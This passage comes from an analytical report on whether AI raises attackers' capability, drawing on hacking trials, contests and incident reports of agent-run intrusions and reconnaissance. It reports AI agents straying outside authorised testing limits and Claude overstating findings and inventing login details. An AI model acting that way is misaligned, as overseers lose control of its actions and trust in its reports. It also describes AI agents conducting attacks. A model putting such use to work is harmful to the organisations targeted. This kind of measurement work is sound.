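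Saved copies seem best for routine comparisons between models, with an occasional live test on consenting companies to measure how much the saved copies underestimate agents. Researchers would need another experiment to learn whether the information helps an attacker. They could build a simulated company with a public web presence and an internal network, have agents and human analysts research it separately, and give their reports to comparable attack teams. Comparing how often and how quickly those teams got in would directly measure the value of the agents' reconnaissance.

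## How much does AI help people in controlled hacking trials?

In the main randomised hacking trial, AI chatbots from 2025 gave people little measurable help, but the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. A smaller experiment in 2026 gave experienced security testers an AI agent and found a very large benefit. None of these trials measured how well people research other people, so they are only indirect evidence for that kind of reconnaissance.

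### RAND's trial of 157 people

AISI commissioned RAND to test whether AI helps less skilled attackers. Aguirre and colleagues ran the trial between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 participants, some novices and others with technical backgrounds. Half, chosen at random, could use AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other half worked without AI.

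Participants had eight hours to work on three simulated attacks, each a series of questions leading to a complete operation. The attacks covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws.

On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. The speed differences were not statistically significant, and neither were most of the differences in completion rates. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

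The failures on the harder attacks suggest that chatbots enabled fewer than one in five people to complete them, since a rate that high would almost certainly have produced a noticeable number of successes. However, a completion rate, like a benchmark that scores only flags, would not show whether AI helped people get further on attacks they didn't finish.

Refusals also held participants back. Half of those with AI access had at least one request refused, and 40% of those refused needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured the benefit of models with safeguards in place, and attackers using models with weaker safeguards might gain more.

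An earlier trial also found no significant overall improvement in performance with AI. For CyberSecEval 3, a set of security tests published in 2024, Meta asked 62 employees to attempt one hacking challenge with only the internet and then another with the company's Llama 3 405B model. Everyone used AI second, so practice on the first challenge could have affected the comparison, and the model is now far out of date.

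### What differences could the RAND trial detect?

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With n people in each group and a success rate of about p, the smallest difference that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% significance level is roughly

2.8 × √[2p(1 − p)/n]

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, from the significance level, and 0.84, from the 80% target. RAND had about 78 people in each group. At a success rate of 50%, where random variation is greatest, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 22 points or more. If AI had raised the success rate from 40% to 55%, the trial would have had about a 50% chance of missing the effect.

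Smaller groups make this much worse. RAND's summary doesn't say how many participants were novices or how many people attempted each attack, so the table below uses illustrative fractions of the sample.

| Share of the sample analysed | People per group | Smallest difference reliably detected |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 78 | 22 points |
| Half, for example if half were novices | 39 | 32 points |
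| A third, for example if each person attempted one attack | 26 | 39 points |
| A sixth, for example novices on one attack | 13 | 55 points |

If half the participants were novices and all of them attempted the easiest attack, the 95% interval for their 18-point gain would run from about −4 to +40 points. A trial of that size would detect a true 18-point gain about a third of the time. RAND would have needed about 120 novices in each group to detect it 80% of the time.

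The evidence that AI helps novices more than technical participants is weaker still. The two gains differ by 13 points, but if the sample was split evenly between the two groups, the interval for the difference runs from about −18 to +44 points. A trial would need about 1,850 people to reliably detect a true difference of 13 points. Aguirre and colleagues say only that the pattern may reflect the "skill-levelling" seen in other studies, where AI helps the weakest performers most.

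Comparing many small groups makes false positives more likely. Two skill levels and three attacks give six comparisons. If AI had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 26% chance of at least one result significant at the 5% level.

Studies in this field often have low statistical power. A study of the median size reported in Paskov and colleagues' interviews, split into two equal groups, could reliably detect only differences of about 27 points or more.

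### Did AI mainly help people get started?

Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that AI gave participants some basic skills, more motivation to continue, or both. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) describes something similar in a case study of one student new to hacking, who found an AI agent's structure and guidance useful.

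Motivation could matter a lot outside the laboratory. Many would-be attackers probably give up early, and an AI system that keeps them trying would increase the number who succeed. RAND therefore advises companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

RAND's summary doesn't describe the questions, and it mentions reconnaissance only as something that AI can support according to industry reports. The first questions may well have involved technical reconnaissance, because an attacker usually needs to find out what a system is running before attacking it, so the early-stage result is at most a hint that AI helps people examine systems.

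AI may enable weaker people to reach later questions, which could partly explain why it appears not to help on them. Comparing times only among finishers creates the same bias. In an invented example, each group has 40 novices. Without AI, 20 pass the first stage and 10 of those finish. With AI, 20 similar novices pass and 10 of them finish, but 10 weaker novices also pass and two of them finish. The share of people who finish after passing the first stage falls from 50% to 40%, even though AI made nobody perform worse and two more people completed the attack.

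Researchers can avoid this problem by counting everyone who started. In the example, the completion rate rises from 25% to 30%. They can also report how many of the original participants reached each stage, which would show where AI helped without comparing two differently selected groups.

### Agents solved the same challenges for under $20

Sperisen and colleagues at RAND later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and a person had to help only when a process stopped responding.

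Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install the software could now solve these challenges. That seems likely, although researchers ran the test and no novices took part. The targets also had no active defenders, as in most of the benchmarks described earlier.

The retest used newer models and also had them work as agents that could run commands themselves. RAND didn't test the older models as agents or give people the newer ones as chatbots, so the retest can't show how much of the improvement came from each change.

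One model also used progress that another model had left behind on a target. RAND presents this as a security risk, since attackers could exploit systems that a company has only partly repaired after an earlier attack. That run also took less time and money than it would have on a fresh target. Even if the true total cost were several times higher, it would still be small compared with the cost of eight hours of skilled work.

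### Why do human trials go out of date so quickly?

RAND's participants used the leading models of August 2025, and the trial ended in January 2026. Publicly available agents could solve every challenge by April, so the results were already a badly outdated measure of what novices could do with AI when RAND published them on 28 May.

AISI measures this progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for the tasks that the model can complete with a given reliability. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon for hacking tasks at 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the horizon would roughly quadruple between August 2025 and the publication of RAND's trial. Even at the slower rate AISI estimated in November 2025, it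 would more than double. Newer models have since exceeded both projections.

Time horizons measure what AI can do alone, so they don't show how quickly human uplift grows. But they suggest that if a human trial takes a year to design, run and publish, attackers will usually have stopped using the models it tested by the time the results come out.

A developer may also update a model or its safety filters during a trial, so that later participants receive different help from earlier ones. Paskov and colleagues classify nine methodological problems in human uplift studies, and this is the only one they consider specific to language models.

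Keeping the same model version throughout the trial makes the results easier to interpret, but it also means the model will be old by the end. RAND's quick reruns of the tasks with newer agents are a good supplement. They are cheap and show whether the original tasks are still hard for AI, though they can't show how much AI helps people.

People's skill with AI changes too. A novice in 2025 may have used a chatbot only occasionally, while a novice two years later may have spent hundreds of hours working with agents. Paskov and colleagues therefore list training participants to a similar level as a possible solution. This would reduce random variation between participants, but a trained group may no longer represent typical attackers.

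### Why might people get less from a model than it can do alone?

People may give a model too little information, follow its mistakes or work more slowly than an agent. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, observed these problems at a 24-hour university hacking contest with 17 new challenges. They gave 41 of the 95 contestants a chat assistant that could use three Claude models, including Opus 4.1, which RAND's participants had also used. They also ran four agents on the same challenges with those three models.

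The best agent scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It took about four hours and cost roughly $95. It used Sonnet 4.5, which contestants could also use through the chat assistant, so access to a better model doesn't explain its success. This suggests that some of the improvement in RAND's retest also came from running the model as an agent.

Tang and colleagues' chat logs help explain the difference. Contestants most often gave the assistant a whole challenge with a short instruction and left out details it needed. When the assistant suggested a command, they usually returned the output in under half a minute, and they rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions after reviewing them. Many were therefore doing little more than copying text between the assistant and their computer, which an agent can do much faster. Inexperienced contestants also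 tended to stick with a mistaken approach that the assistant had suggested.

Contestants who reported more experience with AI succeeded in 62% of tasks with a known outcome, compared with 27% for less experienced contestants. Novice AI users also accounted for 91% of the refusals. These are only correlations in a small group of volunteers, and the experienced AI users may also have been better at hacking.

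The comparison with agents has several weaknesses. The 4,900-point score came from the best of 12 combinations of agent and model. With the same model, Sonnet 4.5, the four agents solved between 3 and 12 of the 17 challenges, so the design of the agent mattered a great deal. Agents could also attempt each challenge up to three times. Tang and colleagues did not randomly assign contestants to work with or without AI, so their study can't show how much the assistant helped.

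A person can still improve a strong agent's results. The developers of the best agent returned to the five challenges it had failed and occasionally intervened, for example to stop it from repeatedly trying to fix the same technical problem. The agent then solved two more and reached 5,700 points, enough for first place. However, the developers knew which challenges the agent had failed, and a typical attacker would not have an agent's own developers to help.

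### Experienced testers with an agent

The strongest evidence that current AI can help people hack comes from *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing, in which an organisation authorises someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. They paired people with similar experience and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI agent. The other member could not use any language model.

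Each participant had eight hours to test an identical simulated company network. The agent used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model that the researchers chose partly because it rarely refused to help with authorised testing. They also ran the agent once without a person.

| Measure | People without AI | People with AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed findings (average) | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
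| Score, weighted by severity (average) | 26.8 | 66.0 | 76 |
| Had a finding inside the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Went outside the authorised limits | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI had both a higher score and more findings. The share of people who got into the internal network was 50 percentage points higher with AI, with a 95% interval of roughly 24 to 76 points if we ignore the pairing. An experiment with 20 people per group can reliably detect only differences of about 44 points or more, and this difference was above that threshold. The AI cost about $7.50 per person.

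Several differences may explain why this experiment found a clear benefit and RAND's did not. Yu and colleagues' participants used a newer model in an agent that could act on the network directly, and they had enough experience to judge the agent's suggestions. The researchers also gave credit for each confirmed finding, while RAND's main measure required participants to complete a whole attack.

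AI still helped experienced participants, which fits poorly with the idea that it mainly helps novices. But the highest individual score, 158, came from someone working without AI, while the highest score with AI was 135. The group without AI also made 16 distinct findings that nobody with AI made, 11 of them in the two most serious categories.

### What does the experiment show about reconnaissance?

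Participants in Yu and colleagues' experiment started with a single network address and a list of what they could test. They had to find the other systems themselves, so the task included technical reconnaissance on an organisation. The researchers didn't score this reconnaissance separately, and participants didn't have to research the organisation's staff or public records.

The closest available measure of reconnaissance is the number of systems on which each person found at least one weakness. The average was 5.7 with AI and 2.6 without it. Almost all of this difference arose because more people with AI got into the internal network. Among those who got in, the average was 7.8 with AI and 8.0 without.

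Only three people without AI got in, and they were probably among the most skilled. If AI let weaker testers get in and then explore as widely as those three, it may have helped considerably with both breaking in and exploring, even though the results seem to show a benefit only for breaking in.

The agent alone had more findings than the average person using AI, but it never got into the internal network. Yu and colleagues suggest that people and AI together can achieve what neither easily achieves alone. The logs give some support for this, because the agent kept working on a system that led no further, while one participant told the AI to move to another system and then got in. But the researchers ran the agent by itself only once. Even if an agent got in as often as people with AI did, 65% of the time, it would have a 35% chance of failing in a single run.

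Participants with AI reported 411 possible findings, compared with 139 from those without it, so reviewers had about three times as many claims to check. They rejected about a quarter of the AI group's claims and about a fifth of the other group's. Some reports also attributed a real weakness to the wrong machine, which would waste the time of an attacker who relied on them.

Human supervision did not keep the agents within the authorised limits. Participants with AI took 505 out-of-scope actions, compared with 8 in the other group, although four people accounted for 87% of the 505. This is another reason to enforce these limits through the network.

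### Contests with many more people

Hacking contests can include many more people than laboratory trials, but contestants usually choose whether to use AI. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports the results of NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges. About 73% of 120 AI-agent teams completed at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams. People supervised the AI teams, so the contest did not test agents working alone.

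The difference could partly reflect who entered, since a team that sets up an AI agent for a contest may be more committed or technically skilled than an average human-only team. Both percentages also leave out teams that registered but didn't attempt any challenges. Hundreds of teams make the estimates more precise but don't remove this kind of bias.

AI teams' advantage over human-only teams was largest among lower-ranked teams. Hack The Box, which ran the contest, reports in a briefing that AI teams in the top 5% solved challenges at 1.69 times the rate of their human-only counterparts. The overall ratio for medium-difficulty challenges was 3.89. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32.

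This seems to support the idea that AI helps weaker performers most, but some of the pattern arises because no team can solve more than 100% of the challenges. AI teams can solve at most four times as many challenges as human teams that solve 25%, and at most about 1.7 times as many as human teams that solve 60%. Hack The Box uses the results to advise companies on where to deploy AI and which staff to retain, so independent analysis would be useful.

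### The choice of task matters

Two biology trials show how much the task can affect the result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 153 novices attempted a series of tasks in a physical laboratory. About four of those with AI (5.2%) completed the core series, compared with about five of those with only the internet (6.6%). The participants with AI seemed somewhat more likely to get through the intermediate steps. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) instead gave novices biology tasks on a computer, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. AI can provide an answer directly on a computer, but a novice in a laboratory still has to carry out the procedure by hand.

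Researching a person is probably more like the computer tasks, because it mainly involves finding, comparing and interpreting information, and the researcher doesn't have to make an attack work on a particular machine. A weak result in a hacking trial is therefore a poor reason to expect little uplift in this kind of reconnaissance. The comparison with biology is limited, though, because a model's training data may include the answer to a biology question but will often include nothing about a private individual, so the model must find the right sources.

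None of the hacking trials directly tested how much AI agents help people with target reconnaissance. Participants in RAND's trial and in Yu and colleagues' trial attacked computer systems. Tang and colleagues' contest included OSINT, but they grouped it with coding and hardware challenges and gave no separate result. In this mixed category, agents' solve rate was on average about 11 points higher than human teams' across five challenges, and most of that difference came from a single challenge. Tang and colleagues report a difference of 55.6 points, which is the sum of the five differences.

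The profiling study by Paleka, Lermen and colleagues comes closer, but it had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show how much AI improves a person's work. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to work with or without AI and then measured how well they researched individuals.

Such a trial would be feasible. Participants could compile files on consenting volunteers with or without an agent, as in the invented example used earlier to explain uplift. Researchers could also run the agent on its own.

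A controlled trial might not need hundreds of participants, because each participant could research several volunteers. If 40 people in each group researched ten volunteers each, the trial would produce 400 files per group. These would provide less information than 400 files by different people, since a skilled participant tends to do well on all ten. With a correlation of 0.2 between one participant's results, they would be equivalent to about 143 independent files. The trial could then reliably detect a difference of about 17 points, compared with 31 points if each participant researched only one volunteer. The volunteers would also need to be varied, because testing only ten people with large public profiles would provide little information about people who are hard to find.

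## What do reports of real attacks show?

Reports of real attacks show that attackers use AI to research their targets, and that by late 2026 some let agents carry out large parts of an intrusion. The reports do not reliably estimate uplift, because they rarely show how the same attackers would have done without AI.

### Google's reports, from chatbots to agents

In November 2025, Google reported that state-backed groups from North Korea, Iran and China were using Gemini at every stage of their operations, including reconnaissance. One group with suspected links to China used it to research targets and later to get technical help once inside a victim's systems. Google could see this directly because the conversations took place on its own service. An Iranian group gave Gemini a program that contained the address of its control server, which helped Google disrupt the group's campaign.

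The same report described the first malware that Google had seen query a language model during a live operation. A Russian state-backed group used it against Ukraine to collect documents and details of infected computers. The group used another developer's model, so Google's evidence came from the malware rather than from Gemini conversations.

By February 2026, Google could connect some of this research to later attacks. An unidentified group used Gemini to look for email addresses and sensitive account details, and Google soon saw it target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign. This is stronger evidence than the case of the Chinese group and Pakistan described earlier, where Google saw only similar people targeted. But Google didn't report how many recipients fell for the emails, or whether the group could have found the same accounts with a search engine. Its analysts wrote that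 AI let attackers move from research to targeting faster and on a larger scale, but they gave no figures for either.

In May, Google described attackers who used AI to map the hierarchies of finance, security and personnel departments at large companies. One tried to identify the exact model of computer that an important target used. Google said such research would once have taken "significant manual effort" but didn't estimate how much. It also described a group with suspected links to China that ran agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity company. Google inferred that attackers were moving towards systems that could research many targets with little supervision. It didn't report whether the agents' research led to a break-in at either company.

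Some of Google's conclusions in May relied on less direct evidence. Google had high confidence that a criminal group had used AI to find and exploit a previously unknown software flaw, because the group's code looked like the work of a language model. For example, it contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Google didn't believe the group had used Gemini, so it had no conversations to check.

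*AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports that by September, Google had said both criminals and state-backed groups were increasingly using AI to automate and scale their attacks. In November, Google reported what its analysts believe was the first attack that AI ran from start to finish. The system turned newly published security fixes into attacks on the flaws they repaired, then launched those attacks automatically.

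Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that investigators had the system's code and data about victims from an attacker's server. They used comments in the code to infer that the attackers spoke Russian, and the victim data to infer that the attackers were targeting French websites.

One outside expert described the case more cautiously than Google did. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), a Google analyst says the attacker automated the whole process of gaining unauthorised access. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, describes only a system set up to get as far as an "attempted break-in".

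Even if Google's reading is right, the case is weak evidence about target reconnaissance. The system started with a software flaw and looked for places to use it, so it probably needed to know very little about any particular organisation. A campaign from August 2026 is more relevant because attackers used language models to compile lists of targets among the customers of a print-management software company, and then attacked hundreds of organisations.

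### Anthropic's espionage case

Anthropic published the best-known estimate of AI's share of an attack in November 2025. It reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, including reconnaissance, while people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each operation.

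The meaning of this percentage is unclear. If AI replaced 80–90% of the human labour that the campaign would otherwise have needed, each hour of human work achieved five to ten times as much. If AI instead carried out 80–90% of the individual operations, it could have saved much less labour, because an agent can run many unnecessary commands in a few minutes, while the remaining human decisions may take hours.

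Anthropic also reported that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, and it presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which would have reduced the labour Claude saved them.

Ars Technica reported at the time that security researchers outside Anthropic doubted the campaign was as autonomous or novel as the company suggested. They pointed to the small number of successes and the attackers' reliance on existing tools. Critics also complained that Anthropic had published no technical indicators that other companies could use to check its account. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second.

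These criticisms are a good reason to distrust the exact percentage, but a weaker reason to doubt that the campaign happened, since Anthropic could see what the attackers did with its model.

### What investigators find on victims' networks

Security companies such as Palo Alto Networks, which investigates intrusions for its customers, usually see an attack from the victim's side. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) describes one attacker whose agents breached a company's network within hours. In November, Palo Alto Networks published a broader study, *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), which found that agents used standard hacking tools but left distinctive traces.

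*Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) describes a study of more than ten campaigns between July and September 2026. In every one, the attackers first gained access by conventional means and then handed the operation to an agent. The agents carried out reconnaissance from inside the victims' systems, so the campaigns are better evidence about the skill that cyber ranges test, exploring a network after getting in, than about researching an organisation from outside.

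This report, unlike most, includes a human speed for comparison. When a person was in control, the median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds. In one attack, an agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity, or one every 10.5 seconds on average. This suggests the agent was a little over twice as fast, although an average and a median aren't strictly comparable.

Commands per minute are also a poor measure of progress. An agent that tries ten useless commands before finding the right one may appear faster than a person who tries the right one first. The rate also depends on whether idle time is counted. Another campaign involved more than 8,000 commands over 12 days, or only about one every two minutes with idle time included. More useful figures for an attacker would be the time taken to reach a particular goal and the hours of human attention required.

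### The FBI's warning

In the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), a public notice of 5 December, the bureau warned that attackers were using agents to automate several phases of intrusions, from reconnaissance to data theft. ("Super intelligence" here simply means AI. The FBI uses the term because of an executive order from the Trump administration, as Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains.)

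The FBI wrote that these attacks are "significantly faster" than human ones, but it didn't say how much faster or describe the human attacks it compared them to. It also didn't name any victims or say how many incidents there were. According to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), people still chose the targets and supervised the agents in the campaigns investigators had documented so far.

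In an alert of 13 November, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the FBI gave a more specific figure of under three hours for some intrusions to go from initial targeting to privileged access. The FBI took this figure from another organisation's work. The Hacker News attributes it to Microsoft, which was describing several attacks by one group aligned with the Chinese state, so the FBI and the press are repeating one company's observation of one group. It is also unclear how long that group's attacks took before it used agents, or how long its slower attacks took with them.

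US government statements differ on what kind of uplift agents provide. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, wrote in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that agents change only the speed and scale of attacks, not attackers' techniques or the flaws they target. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that Swiss, Italian and German alerts also described familiar attacks moving faster and reaching further. These accounts describe throughput uplift. But the FBI's November alert warned that agents let people with minimal technical expertise carry out complex operations, which would be capability uplift.

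Both claims could be true, because a familiar technique is a new capability for someone who couldn't use it before. But the evidence for throughput uplift is stronger, because investigators can see how many organisations an attacker targeted, while they usually have to guess how skilled the attacker was. Microsoft's case is little help on this question, since a state-aligned group probably had skilled hackers already.

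### How many attacks have people reported?

The most useful overview of published cases is *AI Hacking Incidents*, an online database compiled by the security writer Daniel Miessler. By 17 November 2026, it contained 289 reported attacks in which someone had stated or credibly suspected that attackers used AI. The AI ran the attack on its own in 25 of them, was semi-autonomous in 67, and assisted a person in the other 197.

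| Year | Reported attacks | Autonomous or semi-autonomous | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

The database grades each case by the strength of the evidence that attackers used AI:

- **Confirmed (146 cases):** the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that attackers used AI and has evidence such as usage records or recovered prompts.
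- **Strong (110 cases):** a credible security firm or agency infers AI use from traces such as the style of the code. Google's case of the invented severity score would fit this description.
- **Suspected (33 cases):** AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or based on the attacker's own claims.

A case can be graded "confirmed" even if the attack failed or AI made little difference to it. For example, a group that asked a chatbot one question about a target could qualify if the provider has a record of the conversation. Only 57 of the 289 cases have reports from two or more independent publishers. Miessler (2026) acknowledges in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* that the database has missed some cases and got others wrong.

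The database counts published reports, and their number depends on much more than the number of attacks:

reports = attacks × share using AI × share detected × share in which someone recognises AI × share published

If reports continue at the rate so far, there will be about 200 in 2026, 2.5 times as many as in 2025. AI use has probably risen a lot, but investigators have also become better at recognising it and more interested in writing about it. If they recognised AI twice as often and published the same share of cases, the number of reports would double even if attackers' behaviour didn't change.

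The rising share of autonomous attacks has a similar problem, because these attacks are more newsworthy. As a hypothetical example, if agents ran 10% of all AI-assisted attacks, and each of those was five times as likely to lead to a published report as an attack where AI only helped, agents would account for 36% of the reports. This bias is unlikely to explain the whole rise from none of the 27 cases in 2024 to 79 of 177 (45%) in 2026, particularly as several companies and governments describe the same change. But it does make 45% a poor estimate of how common such attacks are.

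The database can also understate the scale of attacks, because it counts each operation once however many victims it has. The Hacker News reports that one campaign, attributed by the security company CrowdStrike to a group based in China, targeted more than 200 organisations. Government statements don't show the scale either. CISA has said only that it responded to "numerous" incidents, and a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*).

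The total is an even worse measure of AI use in reconnaissance. Many of the earlier cases are frauds in which the reported use of AI was to impersonate someone with a cloned voice or faked video. Research on individuals is probably among the most undercounted uses of AI, because it usually leaves no trace on the victim's systems. If the attacker runs a model on their own computer, no AI provider sees the research either.

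### Why is uplift so hard to infer from these cases?

A few reports give the number of attempts and successes. In CrowdStrike's case, the attackers planted malware at nine of the 200 or so organisations, a success rate of about 4.5%. Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026) reports that agents in another campaign attacked more than 1,200 websites and breached more than 100 companies, and that some successful intrusions cost roughly $50. IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) gives similar figures.

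These figures are rough estimates of p₁, the success rate with AI. To calculate uplift, we would also need p₀, the success rate without it. If similar attackers working by hand would have breached 1% of the websites, the agents were very effective, but if conventional automated software would have breached 8%, the agents added nothing to the success rate.

The $50 figure also leaves out failed attempts, so it is not the cost per breach. There were about 12 attempts for each breach, so if every attempt cost $50, each breach would have cost about $600. However, the agents may have abandoned many hopeless targets at a much lower cost.

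Trends over time don't show how much AI helps attackers with reconnaissance. Otto reports that Google counted 22 previously unknown flaws that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. AI may well have contributed to the increase, but it could also reflect defenders getting better at detecting such attacks. The count also measures how often attackers exploit new flaws, not how well they research their targets.

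Each company also sees only part of what attackers do. In February 2026, Google's analysts wrote that they had not yet seen agentic capabilities used in real attacks, three months after Anthropic had reported a campaign run largely by an agent. Both companies could have accurately described what they had seen. AI providers often see an attacker's questions without learning what happened to the target, while security companies see the intrusion but not the research that came before it.

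Western AI developers may see a shrinking share of attackers' AI use. The FBI examined attackers' installations of one widely used agent system and found that Chinese models were the most common. Attackers who expect a provider to report them also have a good reason to use a model they can run themselves.

The cases that investigators see may not be typical. Google's analysts found that automated attacks tended to be fast but noisy, which makes them easier to detect than a careful human intrusion. That would make agents look more common than they are. But an attacker who uses AI only to research an employee, then writes the email by hand, will look like any other fraudster, so investigators would probably record the attack as one without AI, even if the research was crucial.

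Attackers who adopt AI may also differ from those who don't. If well-funded groups adopt agents first, their attacks will probably succeed more often even if the agents don't help. Researchers avoided this problem in the Braunschweig phishing experiment by randomly choosing who received generic emails, which isn't possible with incident reports.

### What should an incident report contain?

Investigators can't run an attack twice, but they could publish enough information for a rough estimate of uplift:

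| Information | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Every organisation or person the attacker targeted, including failures | The success rate |
| Human hours and AI costs for each stage | Whether AI saved labour, and whether any saving came from reconnaissance |
| The share of the AI's findings that were correct | How much checking the attacker had to do, and whether mistakes harmed bystanders |
| Which targets the attacker researched with AI, and what happened to each | Whether research preceded an attack on the same target |
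| Results from the same attacker before adopting AI, and from similar attackers without it | The baseline |
| How investigators identified the AI's role, and why they chose this case | How reliable and typical the case is |

The baseline is the hardest to obtain, although investigators who follow a group for years may already have much of it. Suppose a group targeted 20 organisations a month before it adopted an agent and 60 a month afterwards. A simple comparison would credit the agent with 40 more. If similar groups without agents went from 20 to 30 over the same period, a better estimate is

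(60 − 20) − (30 − 20) = 30 more organisations a month

Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It assumes that, without the agent, the first group would have grown at the same rate as the others. That assumption would be wrong if the group adopted an agent because it was already planning to expand. Investigators would also have to allow for noisy agents making more of the group's targets visible. Combining cases in a shared database of AI misuse, as RAND has recommended, would make it easier to find suitable comparison groups.

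AI providers could learn about uplift from what attackers do after losing access to a model. Google says it disables the accounts of attackers it catches, so it could work with security companies to see whether those groups then contact fewer people or send less personalised messages. A sudden drop in either would suggest that the model had been useful to them. No change would be harder to interpret, because the group might have managed just as well without AI or might have switched to another company's model the same day.

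## Can gathering public information count as dangerous uplift?

Gathering public information can count as dangerous uplift when the effort it takes has been protecting people. Many potential fraud victims are probably safe because researching them would cost more than a fraudster could expect to steal. Cheaper research weakens that protection, but it matters much less when another part of the attack is the main expense.

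### The case against: anyone could already find it

Much of what an agent reports about a person or a company is already online. If an attacker could find the same facts with a search engine, the agent seems to add little. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turns this argument into a method by defining marginal risk as the extra risk a technology creates compared with a reference point, such as web search or an existing model. The paper covers open-weight models, but *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) applies the same reasoning to search, where the right comparison for an AI system is the web search people already have.

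In biology, for example, open-weight models can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so can the internet. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies in which language models did not significantly improve access to such information. They add that information may not be the main barrier to an attack.

Their method has six steps. The table applies these steps to a fraudster who researches an employee and then writes to that employee, posing as their manager.

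| Step | Applied to reconnaissance |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | The attacker has little money and no technical training. A spy agency would need a separate analysis. |
| 2. Establish the existing risk | Fraudsters already research valuable victims by hand and send other people generic messages. |
| 3. List the existing defences | Spam filters, staff training and bank checks stop some attempts. |
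| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | AI-personalised emails drew about 1.8 times as many clicks as generic ones at Braunschweig, but nobody has measured the effect on losses. |
| 5. Ask how easily defenders could respond | Filters can improve, but a company can't see an attacker reading about its staff on other websites. |
| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | The answer depends on future AI prices and on whether research is the attacker's main cost. |

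Kapoor and colleagues applied this test to seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete. The study on spear phishing did not cover existing defences, evidence of marginal risk, or its own assumptions. The researchers conclude only that the incomplete studies don't show an increase in risk on their own, not that they were wrong.

However, under this method a tool can add risk even when people could already get the same result without it. Kapoor and colleagues also applied the method to fake sexual images of real people, which image-editing software had made possible for decades. They still judged the marginal risk considerable, partly because AI made the images much easier for non-experts to produce. By the same reasoning, an agent that finds only what a patient person could find might still add a lot of risk.

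The two sides are most likely to disagree at the third step. Kapoor and colleagues' examples of defences are deliberate measures, such as spam filters and laws. Nobody designed the effort that research takes as a defence, so it is easy to overlook. An analyst who omits it will conclude that an agent changes almost nothing, while one who includes it may conclude that the agent removes the main defence most people had.

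The results also go out of date. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open-weight models added little risk in finding software flaws, on the stated assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically. By 2026, Google had high confidence that criminals had used AI to find and exploit a previously unknown flaw.

### The case for: cost was the protection

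US lawyers use the term "practical obscurity" for the protection people get when facts about them are public but hard to find and combine. The idea goes back to *U.S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee For Freedom of Press* (1989), a Supreme Court decision about criminal records.

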